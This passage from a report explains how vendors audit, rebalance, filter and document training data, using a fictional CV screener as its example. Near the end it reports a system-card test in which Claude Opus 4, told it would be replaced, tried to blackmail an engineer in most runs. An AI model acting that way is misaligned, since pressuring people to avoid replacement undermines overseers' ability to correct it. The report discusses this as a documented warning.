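H stands for uncertainty, *Y* is the label, *A* is the attribute and *Â* is a model's guess at the attribute from the input alone. Utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. Detectability is how much the guess reduces uncertainty about the attribute. The framework also adjusts both scores for chance. The auditor trains separate guessing models for each diagnosis when the disease determines what the input looks like, as with a tumour in a photograph, so that the models can't infer the attribute from the disease.

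Drenkow and colleagues first audited a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, which developers use to train models that recognise cancer:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Patient's skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size matter because they can reveal the clinic or the camera. If one clinic sent mostly malignant cases, a model could score well by recognising that clinic's pictures, then fail elsewhere. To estimate how much such a shortcut could hurt performance, the researchers planted an artificial mark that correlated with the diagnosis in training, then reversed the correlation in testing. At the levels of utility in the table, the model's AUC fell by up to about 0.2. This is a worst case because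 the mark was perfectly detectable.

The framework also revealed risks in text and tables. In doctors' notes, clinical specialty predicted two of three kinds of stigmatising language better than the patient's race or sex did. But specialty is itself a proxy for race, because about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were the absence of a value. A missing test result can show which hospital treated a patient if hospitals have different rules for ordering tests.

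G-AUDIT can test only recorded attributes, and an expert has to decide whether a high score reflects a flaw in the data or a valid medical relationship. Low scores can also be misleading. In the CV example, the uncertainty about who got a job is 0.494 bits, and knowing the applicant's sex reduces it by only 0.003 bits, even though the label ratio is 0.67. The reviewer should therefore use the scores to rank attributes and calculate the ratios separately. The score of zero for skin colour also doesn't show that a model trained on these photographs would work equally well on dark skin.

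### Searching for harmful or unlawful content

The vendor should also look for material that it cannot lawfully hold or doesn't want a model to reproduce, such as images of child abuse, incitement to violence or stolen personal details. The risk is large in web data but small in CVs, where it comes mostly from health details and home addresses. The usual tools are digital fingerprints of known illegal images, lists of words, and classifiers that score each item. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), from the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes a search that used fingerprints and other methods to find 3,226 entries suspected of being child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public set of more than five billion links to web images.

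A classifier's count needs correcting before the vendor reports it:

harmful items ≈ items flagged × precision ÷ recall

Precision is the share of flagged items that prove harmful when a person checks them, and recall is the share of known harmful items that the classifier flags. If the classifier flags 2,000 items with a precision of 60% and a recall of 80%, the dataset contains about 1,500 harmful items. The classifier has missed 300 of them and flagged 800 harmless ones.

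Nobody can read the largest datasets in full. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the training text alone came to more than 10 trillion tokens. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need roughly 57,000 years to read it. Reviewers therefore read samples, which can miss harmful documents. If a random sample of *n* documents contains no harmful ones, the harmful share of the whole dataset could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. For a sample of 10,000, that limit is 0.03%, or 1.5 million harmful documents in a dataset of five billion. Reading extra samples from the riskiest websites is a better use of time than enlarging the random sample.

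### Recording the findings

The vendor should record the findings in the datasheet. A useful entry gives the result, the method, the date, what the vendor did about the problem and what remains unresolved, because a buyer can't assess the data from "We reviewed the data for bias" alone. For the CV data, the entry should include the label ratio of 0.67, the results of the rereading and a warning that "hired" reflects past managers' choices.

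Some evidence suggests that datasheets help engineers notice problems. Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, gave 23 participants a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while using it for a task. The 11 who also had a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12. However, the study was small, and the participants knew that a researcher was listening. It also doesn't show whether engineers with a deadline would read the datasheet, or abandon a dataset because of it.

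The quality of a datasheet also depends on the people who fill it in. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company for *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. The practitioners had trouble seeing how the questions related to responsible AI. A vendor could address this by explaining beside each question why it matters. For example, collection dates matter because hiring practices change.

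### What the law requires

Article 10 of the AI Act will make much of this review compulsory for high-risk systems, including CV screeners, from December 2027. Vendors will have to document the origin and preparation of their data, identify gaps, and examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The article contains no formula or threshold, and Ceccon and colleagues complain that it leaves vendors to guess how much effort is enough. The article also doesn't require vendors to publish the results of the review.

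Article 53 of the same Act and a California law do require publication, though both deal more with the sources of data than with bias. Since August 2025, vendors of new general-purpose models in the EU have had to publish a summary of the training content. Vendors of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that one purpose of the summary is to help assess the diversity of the data. But vendors need to describe the demographic make-up of the whole dataset only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. They must also list the web domains that supplied the most content, up to the top 10%. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine vendors up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

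In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. The template requires domain names, but OpenAI gives types of site, such as "legal and government resources". It calls the data multilingual "with strong English coverage" and provides no demographic breakdown. A company building a hiring tool on the model could not calculate any representation ratios from this summary.

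The threat of fines seems to have increased the number of summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 on 7 August and reported that no vendor had listed the specific websites it crawled. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries, and 46 models still lack one. The lab gives its best grades to summaries from small or open developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. It gives GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

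Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation about the training data of generative AI systems that are available to Californians and date from 2022 or later. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, lists 12 categories of information, including copyright, personal data and collection dates, but none covers how well the data represent different groups. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure as short and Anthropic's as more structured. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs and names no dataset.

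Another law firm, Davis+Gilbert, notes that AB 2013 sets no specific penalty. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law anyway. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), a federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI, the company appealed, and the appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November. Whatever the court decides, a CV screener that only ranks applications is neither a general-purpose model nor generative AI, so neither law requires its vendor to publish a summary. An employer that wants to see the label ratio will have to ask for it before signing the contract.

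## Changing the training data and measuring the effect on the model

The vendor of the fictional CV screener now knows of two faults in its data. Women make up 30% of the records but 45% of job applicants, and employers hired 8% of the women compared with 12% of the men, mostly because of unfair decisions. A vendor can change its data in four ways, which suit different faults:

| Correction | Fault it can repair | What it leaves in place |
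|---|---|---|
| Collect more records | Too few examples of a group or situation | Unfair labels, if the new records come from the same decision-makers |
| Reweight or resample | Wrong proportions of groups or labels | Errors in individual labels |
| Relabel, or predict something else | Labels that are wrong or measure the wrong thing | Gaps in who appears in the data |
| Filter content out | Harmful, private or dangerous material | Whatever the filter misses, and anything the model receives later |

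### Correcting the CV data

The most useful new records would come from employers who gave every applicant a trial shift, because those records would show how well people other managers turned away can do the job. Such records are rare and expensive, so most vendors will first try to make better use of the data they have.

Reweighting changes how much each record counts in training. A record with a weight of 2 has the same effect as two copies of it, so resampling, which means duplicating or deleting records, does much the same job. A standard formula gives each combination of group *g* and label *y* the weight

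*w*(*g*, *y*) = P(*g*) × P(*y*) ÷ P(*g*, *y*)

P(*g*) is the share of records in the group, P(*y*) is the share with the label, and P(*g*, *y*) is the share with both. In the example, 30% of the applicants are women and employers hired 10.8% of all applicants. If sex made no difference, hired women would make up 0.30 × 0.108 = 3.24% of the records. But they make up 2.4%, so each of their records gets a weight of 3.24 ÷ 2.4 = 1.35.

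| | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 240 | 1.35 | 324 |
| Women rejected | 2,760 | 0.97 | 2,676 |
| Men hired | 840 | 0.90 | 756 |
| Men rejected | 6,160 | 1.01 | 6,244 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 10.8% for both sexes, which raises the label ratio from 0.67 to 1. Women still make up only 30% of the total. To raise that share to 45%, the vendor would multiply every woman's weight by 0.45 ÷ 0.30 = 1.5 and every man's by 0.55 ÷ 0.70 = 0.79.

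The weights leave the "rejected" label on the CVs of the roughly 166 women who, judging by the recruiters' rereading, deserved to be hired, so the model still learns to mark down CVs like theirs. If managers turned away every woman with a career break, the training data contains no examples of such women being hired that could be given extra weight.

Relabelling corrects the old managers' wrong rejections directly. Rereading all 8,920 rejected applications at two minutes each would take about 300 hours, which is feasible for a commercial product. Rereading only the women's applications would introduce a bias against men, because the managers wrongly rejected some men too. The women's hiring rate would rise to 13.5% while the men's stayed at 12%, giving a label ratio of 1.13. If every label is accurate but measures the wrong thing, as when medical costs stood in for illness, the vendor needs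 a new target instead.

There are hundreds of more elaborate methods. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) warn in *BiMi Sheets* that a method that suits one setting may not suit another, and that the documentation often doesn't help people choose. For example, they could not find which definition of fairness the reweighting tool in AIF360, a well-known software toolkit, is meant to achieve. The formula above equalises the rates of favourable labels, so its target is the selection-rate ratio. A vendor that cares more about the error-rate gap may need a different method.

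### What balanced data does to a model

A corrected table of records is only a means to a better model, and the largest controlled experiment on balancing gave mixed results. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text, on up to a billion image-text pairs each. They measured two kinds of bias:

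- Representation bias is a preference for one group where the image contains no evidence, such as rating "man" as a better match than "woman" for a picture with nobody in it.
- Association bias is a link between a group and something else, such as an occupation.

Balancing the data reduced representation bias faster than association bias. Representation bias depended mostly on the data the model saw last. Switching to balanced data for the final 10% of training reduced it effectively, and switching back to the original data for the final 10% largely undid the benefit of earlier balancing. Association bias fell gradually as the model trained longer on balanced data, whether early or late in training. A vendor can therefore fix representation bias by balancing only the last part of the training data, but has to balance most of the data to reduce association bias much.

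The researchers also tried to remove proxies, which are indirect links. Even if the data contain equal numbers of male and female pilots, a model may link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and other pictures show men with machines. Removing these links reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse, probably because the balancing procedure could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

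Balancing the data also had mixed effects on quality. It tended to improve image classification but harm searches that match images with captions. With better-quality data and a newer model design, balancing no longer harmed these searches, and the score on one search test rose from 86% to 87%. Training longer on more of the original data left representation bias about the same and increased association bias.

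*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of about 200 million people in a public image dataset. How often men and women appeared alongside particular categories in the captions predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models and found that the choice of dataset predicted bias better than any other feature of training, while the model's design hardly mattered.

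These results justify working on the data, but they are correlations, so a vendor who changes the counts may not remove 60–70% of the bias. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues changed the counts and concluded that balancing was not enough to make a model behave fairly in use.

### Whether a correction survives later training

Most vendors of hiring tools start with a language model that another company has pretrained on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset of their own or adapt it with written instructions. So it matters to them whether the supplier's work on bias carries over into the finished tool.

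Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that reducing a language model's bias before fine-tuning mostly did not make it less biased afterwards. They used RoBERTa, a language model that is small by today's standards, to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and to spot toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia discussions. Before fine-tuning, they reduced the model's gender stereotypes by removing the part of its word representations that carried them. After fine-tuning on the biographies, the old disparities returned. The model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

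The fine-tuning data explained much more of the final bias. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates was 6.5% higher. But when Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of women's and men's biographies, the pattern of bias across occupations barely changed. Its correlation with the pattern before balancing was 0.94. They attribute this to the wording of the biographies, which balancing doesn't change. If biographies of female surgeons describe their work differently, the model can still learn that difference.

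They also deleted every mention of particular identity groups from the Wikipedia comments. This removed the original pattern of bias only in a model with no pretraining. The pretrained model had already learned associations with words such as "gay", and it classified that word on its own as toxic. So the supplier's data still affected the model's bias, even though the supplier's correction had not lasted.

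*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports a more encouraging result from an earlier experiment. A model trained to reduce bias on one or more tasks kept some of the benefit after it was fine-tuned for another task with no further precautions. Whether a correction survives fine-tuning may therefore depend on how the supplier makes it. Training on a related task may change more of the model than adjusting its word representations does.

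Both experiments used models that are now old. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) studied four larger models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families, which users adapt with instructions instead of fine-tuning. The models had to decide which of two workers a "he" or "she" referred to. It measured gender bias for 40 occupations with and without instructions, and the two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94. Adding examples to the instructions, including balanced ones, left the correlation at 0.90 or more.

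A high correlation means that the same occupations remained the most biased, but the size of the bias can still change. In the largest Llama model, instructions cut the average bias from 22% to 10%. Persistent bias is also less surprising here than it would be after fine-tuning, because instructions don't alter the model itself. A vendor that adapts a model this way may shrink the supplier's biases by using balanced examples, but probably won't remove them.

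In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of language models to follow bias throughout training. The tests use pairs of sentences, one of which fits a stereotype, and a score of 50% means that the model has no overall preference. In one model with a billion parameters, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pretraining, at about the time the model learned to handle ordinary language. Later stages, including training on human preferences, changed the bias only slightly. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar result for cognitive biases, or errors of reasoning, which persisted when researchers swapped the models' fine-tuning datasets.

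Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to tackle bias during pretraining, but their comparison of 25 data recipes does not show a dependable way to do so. Removing text from Reddit reduced gender bias on both tests but moved the scores for race in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter rated highest raised the score on one test by 3.7 points for one body of text and lowered it by 1.85 points for another.

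Some of these differences may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten copies of a smaller model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their overall scores on the same test varied by 3.9 points, and their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points. A vendor that retrains its model once and sees a two-point improvement therefore has little evidence that the change in training data caused it.

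### How a filter can create a bias

Filtering training data to reduce one kind of harm can cause another. In 2022, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares two versions of an earlier model, one trained on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version produced fewer explicit images. But for the prompt "a ceo", it produced almost only images of men, whereas the unfiltered version also produced some images of women.

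OpenAI counted words in the captions to find out why. The filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% but that of "man" by only 6%. The company suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filter itself might be biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* again mentions biases that the filter may have learned.

The company's remedy was to give extra weight to images resembling those the filter had removed. It trained a second classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, then calculated

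weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Caption counts illustrate the same idea. Suppose 1,000 captions mention women and 1,000 mention men, and the filter leaves 860 and 940 of them. Weights of 1,000 ÷ 860 = 1.16 and 1,000 ÷ 940 = 1.06 restore the original balance. After OpenAI applied its weights, the frequencies of the two words were within 1% of their original values.

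This repaired only the damage from the filter. The unfiltered model had also drawn more male than female chief executives, and OpenAI said it was not trying to solve that problem here. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule, because the company had set it to catch nearly everything harmful.

Text filters can do similar damage. Studies from 2021 by Dodge, Welbl and Xu, each with colleagues, examined toxicity filters that removed text by or about minorities. Work by Steed and colleagues shows how this can happen. If a vendor filtered its data with a classifier that treats the word "gay" as toxic, it would remove harmless writing by and about gay people, and the next model would have less of it to learn from. A vendor can check for this by comparing how often the filter removes harmless text about different groups. The first step, counting keywords,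 is quick. OpenAI needed only a few minutes to do it for hundreds of millions of captions.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers also filter training data to keep a model from learning things that could help somebody make a weapon. They can instead train the model afterwards to refuse requests about the subject or suppress what it learned, but anyone with a copy of the model can usually undo that training with a little fine-tuning. This weakness matters most for models with published weights, which the vendor cannot recall.

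In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain sensitive biology. The stricter filter removed all of these, about 8% of the main training documents. In a milder version, a classifier checked the documents from the last phase of training and put back the ones that looked harmless. This check used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

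The filtered models did much worse on questions about sensitive biology, scoring no better than chance in one format, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. This is an improvement, but each of these attacks took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a well-funded group could keep going for much longer.

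Filtering the training data cannot stop a model from using information it receives later. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might, the filtered models answered well. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject, largely prevented this. None of the safeguards held when the researchers combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage.

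Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the model's margin above guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. Performance on tests of general knowledge, science, prose and code did not fall significantly.

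Removing whole documents can discard useful material, such as a biology textbook with one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead had the training process skip individual words and phrases. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving the rest of biology. Their largest filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering by word also preserved more knowledge of biology. The largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, but the effect grew with model size.

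Developers may be able to do more than filter the data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training steps that actively remove medical knowledge from the model during pretraining. Matching an unfiltered model on medical text would then require more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data as after filtering alone.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better for broad subjects than for narrow behaviours. This is plausible because a developer can identify most texts on virology, whereas insults appear in novels, news reports and court records. The report also lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles. Data that pass screening can still give a model unwanted traits, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026).

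Buyers usually have little evidence for judging a developer's filtering. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. OpenAI had disclosed that it filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the data for its open-weight model, but O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer gave precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters for sexual content and personal data and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

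### Testing the finished system

A filter can score well on sample documents and still fail to make the model safer, so the model needs testing too. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on sample documents, and the best one separated nearly all the harmful documents from the harmless ones. But when they added it to their chosen filter as a second check, the trained model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained with no filtering. They suspect this was because the sample documents, which other AI models had written, were too unlike real training data.

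The vendor of the CV screener should therefore compare finished systems, in roughly this way:

1. Before correcting anything, set aside applications from the jobs and country in the statement of intended use. Have experienced recruiters judge them, and leave these records out of all training and reweighting.
2. Train the model several times on the old data and several times on each corrected version, changing the random numbers each time.
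3. Run each model with the instructions, settings and cut-off scores that customers will use.
4. Compare the error-rate gaps, the selection-rate ratios and the overall accuracy, with enough people in each group to detect a difference that matters.

Suppose the vendor measures how much more often the tool ranks qualified women in the bottom half if they have had a career break. In three runs on the old data, the gap is 8, 10 and 9 percentage points. With reweighted data it is 7, 9 and 8 points, an average improvement of one point that could easily be chance. With relabelled data it is 4, 3 and 5 points, so relabelling looks worth the 300 hours of work. The vendor could not have seen this difference between the two corrections from the data table alone, because both bring the label ratio close to 1.

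The vendor should also check that the improvement did not harm other groups, such as older men or applicants with foreign qualifications. If the vendor later switches to a new language model from its supplier, it needs to repeat the whole comparison, even if its own data have not changed.

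## Writing the warnings that accompany a model

Even with relabelled data, the fictional CV screener ranks qualified women in the bottom half about 4 percentage points more often if they have had a career break. The vendor has reduced this fault but has not removed it, so customers need a warning. Vendors usually put such warnings in the model card.

### The parts of a card that act as warnings

A model card can warn buyers by naming the model's intended users, listing out-of-scope uses, giving results for different groups and describing known limitations. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model sort the text of 48 cards under standard headings, corrected its work, and counted the empty headings. The cards were for popular models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, and each had at least 1,000 words,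 so they are probably close to the best current practice.

| Part of the card | Example for the CV screener | Empty in the 48 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Recruiters who have completed the vendor's training | 29% |
| Out-of-scope uses | Rejecting low-ranked applicants unread | 40% |
| Decision thresholds | The cut-off at which the vendor measured its error rates | 94% |
| Results for one factor at a time | Error rates for women and for men | 29% |
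| Results for combined factors | Error rates for women over 50 | 92% |
| Caveats | Lower ranks for women with career breaks | 6% |

Some of these gaps are legitimate. An image generator, for example, has no cut-off score to report. The lack of results for combined factors is more worrying. In the test of gender-guessing programs that Gebru and colleagues describe, separate results for women and for people with dark skin would have understated the errors for darker-skinned women. Even the cards that give results for single factors may not compare groups of people, because a "factor" can also be a language or a type of camera.

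### Rewriting a vague warning

A vendor might write, "The model may reflect biases in its training data. Users should exercise caution." This warning applies to almost any model, so it gives a buyer no reason to choose a different product or use this one differently. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same complaint about the cards for language models, which often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing the test, the failures that occurred or the conditions that made them more likely, such as role-play or a long conversation.

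The vendor can do better with figures it already has. Suppose that 150 of the 600 qualified women in its test had taken a career break of up to two years. The warning could then read:

> We tested version 2.1 in November 2026. It ranked 33 of 150 qualified women with a career break (22%) in the bottom half, compared with 81 of 450 without a break (18%). The test was small, so the true difference could be anything from zero to about 12 percentage points. We have not tested breaks of more than two years, or men with breaks. Recruiters should read every application that shows a break before they fill the interview list.

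A buyer can work out what this would mean for its own applicants. If 50 qualified women with career breaks apply, the tool will put about 11 of them in the bottom half, compared with 9 if it treated them like other women. If 60 applications show a break, reading them at two minutes each takes two hours. The buyer can then decide whether the tool is still worth buying, and an auditor can later check whether recruiters read those applications.

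The warning gives frequencies ("22 in every 100") because people who are less comfortable with numbers understand frequencies better than percentages, according to earlier research cited in *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025). The warning also gives the version number because the next version may behave differently. The recruiters may never open the card, so the vendor should repeat the instruction on the screen where they see the ranking.

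### What vendors actually write

Few cards come close to this, and most contain no warning. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, used keywords to find the sections in 32,111 Hugging Face cards from October 2022. Only 17.4% had a section on limitations, while 74.3% had one on training. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% had a limitations section. At the time, the share of cards with a training section was rising and the share with a limitations section was falling. Warnings were also rare in sections on a model's uses, only 8.1% of which mentioned misuse or unsuitable uses.

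Most existing warnings are copies. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, examined 450,000 model cards from July 2024 and found that 14%, or about 64,000, mentioned risks. Of these, 96% had copied their risk text from a set of 2,672 cards. Only about one in 170 of all the cards examined therefore had its own description of the risks. Copying can be reasonable, because a model compressed to run on a laptop will probably keep most of the original's weaknesses. But the copied text can't describe any new weakness that the compression introduced.

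The most popular models with published weights now appear better documented. Chae and colleagues analysed the 500 most downloaded in January 2026 and found that 498 had a model card and 376 (75%) had fields specifically about safety. Terms related to harmful bias appeared in the documentation of 183 models (37%). These counts are generous because a keyword search can't distinguish a test result from a disclaimer. The amount of safety documentation depended mainly on the developer and almost not at all on the number of downloads. Meta and Google tended to use more safety terms than Alibaba did for its Qwen models.

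Across a wider range of models, the more popular ones do tend to have more documentation. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared 66,909 Hugging Face models and found that the top tenth by downloads had a median card length of 451 words, about twice that of the bottom 80%. Popular cards also had more code examples and links, which may account for much of the extra length. The researchers looked more closely at 18 popular cards, and a keyword check found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them.

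Some of the missing evidence exists in other documents. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) audited 26 models that write computer code, covering 20 topics that included fairness, privacy and the pay of data workers. A language model scored the evidence on each topic from 0 (no mention) to 5 (a specific claim that an outsider can verify), and its scores exactly matched those of human annotators in about three-quarters of cases. The cards alone averaged 1.77. Adding technical papers and other documents that the cards referred to raised the average to 2.82 and the fairness score from 1.15 to 3.15. These scores measure how much a developer disclosed, not how fair the model is.

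A buyer who reads only the card will therefore miss a lot, but Xu and colleagues found that some of the linked documents described a different model or version. A vendor can prevent this confusion by putting the version number beside every result and copying the most important limitations into the card.

### Whether better cards change what readers do

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards affect downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards, averaging about 600 words, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. The researchers compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

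Downloads rose by 29.0% for the 16 models in the second batch (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. For the 26 models in the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the comparison group's 2.4%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this is not very convincing because the holiday also fell within the three weeks after the second batch went online. With so few models, the difference between the batches could be due to chance.

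Downloads measure adoption but don't show whether people use a model correctly. They include automatic downloads by other software, and nobody in this experiment checked what people did with the models. A good warning should also discourage some users. If an employer reads that a screener has never been tested on scanned CVs and buys a different one, the warning has worked, even though the vendor lost a sale.

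Rao and colleagues came closer to measuring readers' judgement. Their system, RiskRAG, searches the cards of similar models and a database of real AI incidents. A language model then turns the results into a list of risks, matches the risks to particular uses and suggests remedies. In the first study, 50 AI developers compared a RiskRAG report with the risk sections of an ordinary card, in a task that included writing to a manager for approval to use a model in hiring. On a five-point scale, they gave RiskRAG 4.46 and the ordinary card 3.40 for covering a wide range of risks, and 4.08 and 3.08 for offering clear ways to reduce them. Although 74% preferred RiskRAG, the participants did not find it significantly easier to understand or more relevant to the task. All 50 were men living in the United States.

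The second study had 115 participants: 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. They chose between two models for a task such as subtitling broadcasts, then read about a real incident and either the RiskRAG report or the ordinary card, and could change their choice. Developers and designers explained their choices significantly better after reading the RiskRAG report, but the improvement among media professionals was not significant. Among developers, 82% changed their minds after reading the RiskRAG report, compared with 76% after reading the ordinary card. For designers, the figures were 70% and 62%.

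These changes of mind are hard to interpret. Every participant had just read about an incident, such as a transcription program inventing violent language during pauses in speech, and this alone may have persuaded many to switch. The study also deliberately paired models of similar quality, so there was no right answer. It therefore provides some evidence that people reason more carefully with a better card, but no evidence that they choose a safer model.

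### Long reports and short labels

A warning also has to compete for attention with the rest of the document. Bogucka and colleagues compared a short card with a full impact assessment report, which covered the same topics in more detail. Their 235 participants were 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the US population by age, sex and race. The documents described two imaginary supermarket systems, one that recognised customers' faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. Each participant read the card for one system and the report for the other, and after each wrote an email recommending or opposing the system.

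| Participants | Email quality with report (out of 5) | Email quality with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Two of the researchers marked the emails without knowing which document the writer had used. They gave credit for discussing risks and mitigations, which have their own section in the card, so the marking may have favoured people who copied its structure. An email could also score well whether it supported or opposed the system, so the marks do not measure whether the writer made a good decision. Still, the gain of at least one point in every group is large, and the shorter document saved time. Some participants thought the card was too simple for a complex decision.

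The developers of the most capable models instead publish "system cards", which describe a model together with its safeguards and can be very long. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, has more than 100 pages. It describes a test in which Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that another model would soon replace it and revealing that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs even when the emails stated that its replacement shared its values.

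This warning is much better than "may behave unexpectedly" because it gives the behaviour, the conditions and the rate. It helps researchers and companies that plan to let the model act on its own. An employer may not have anyone with time to read 100 pages, and would still have to run its own test to learn how the model ranks warehouse applicants.

At the other extreme are graded labels that imitate the EU's energy label for appliances. Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, showed prototypes to 16 people in interviews. The labels covered two programs that classify images, and each combined accuracy, robustness, energy use and speed into a single letter:

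| | MobileNetV3Small | EfficientNetB4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | A | C |
| Accuracy | 63% | 81% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 59% | 68% |
| Energy per image (watt-seconds) | 0.61 | 1.64 |

The less accurate program gets the better grade because it is faster and uses less energy. That program may suit someone sorting holiday photographs, but it would be the wrong choice for most safety-related work. Neither label shows results by group, so a program could get an A while working badly for one part of the population.

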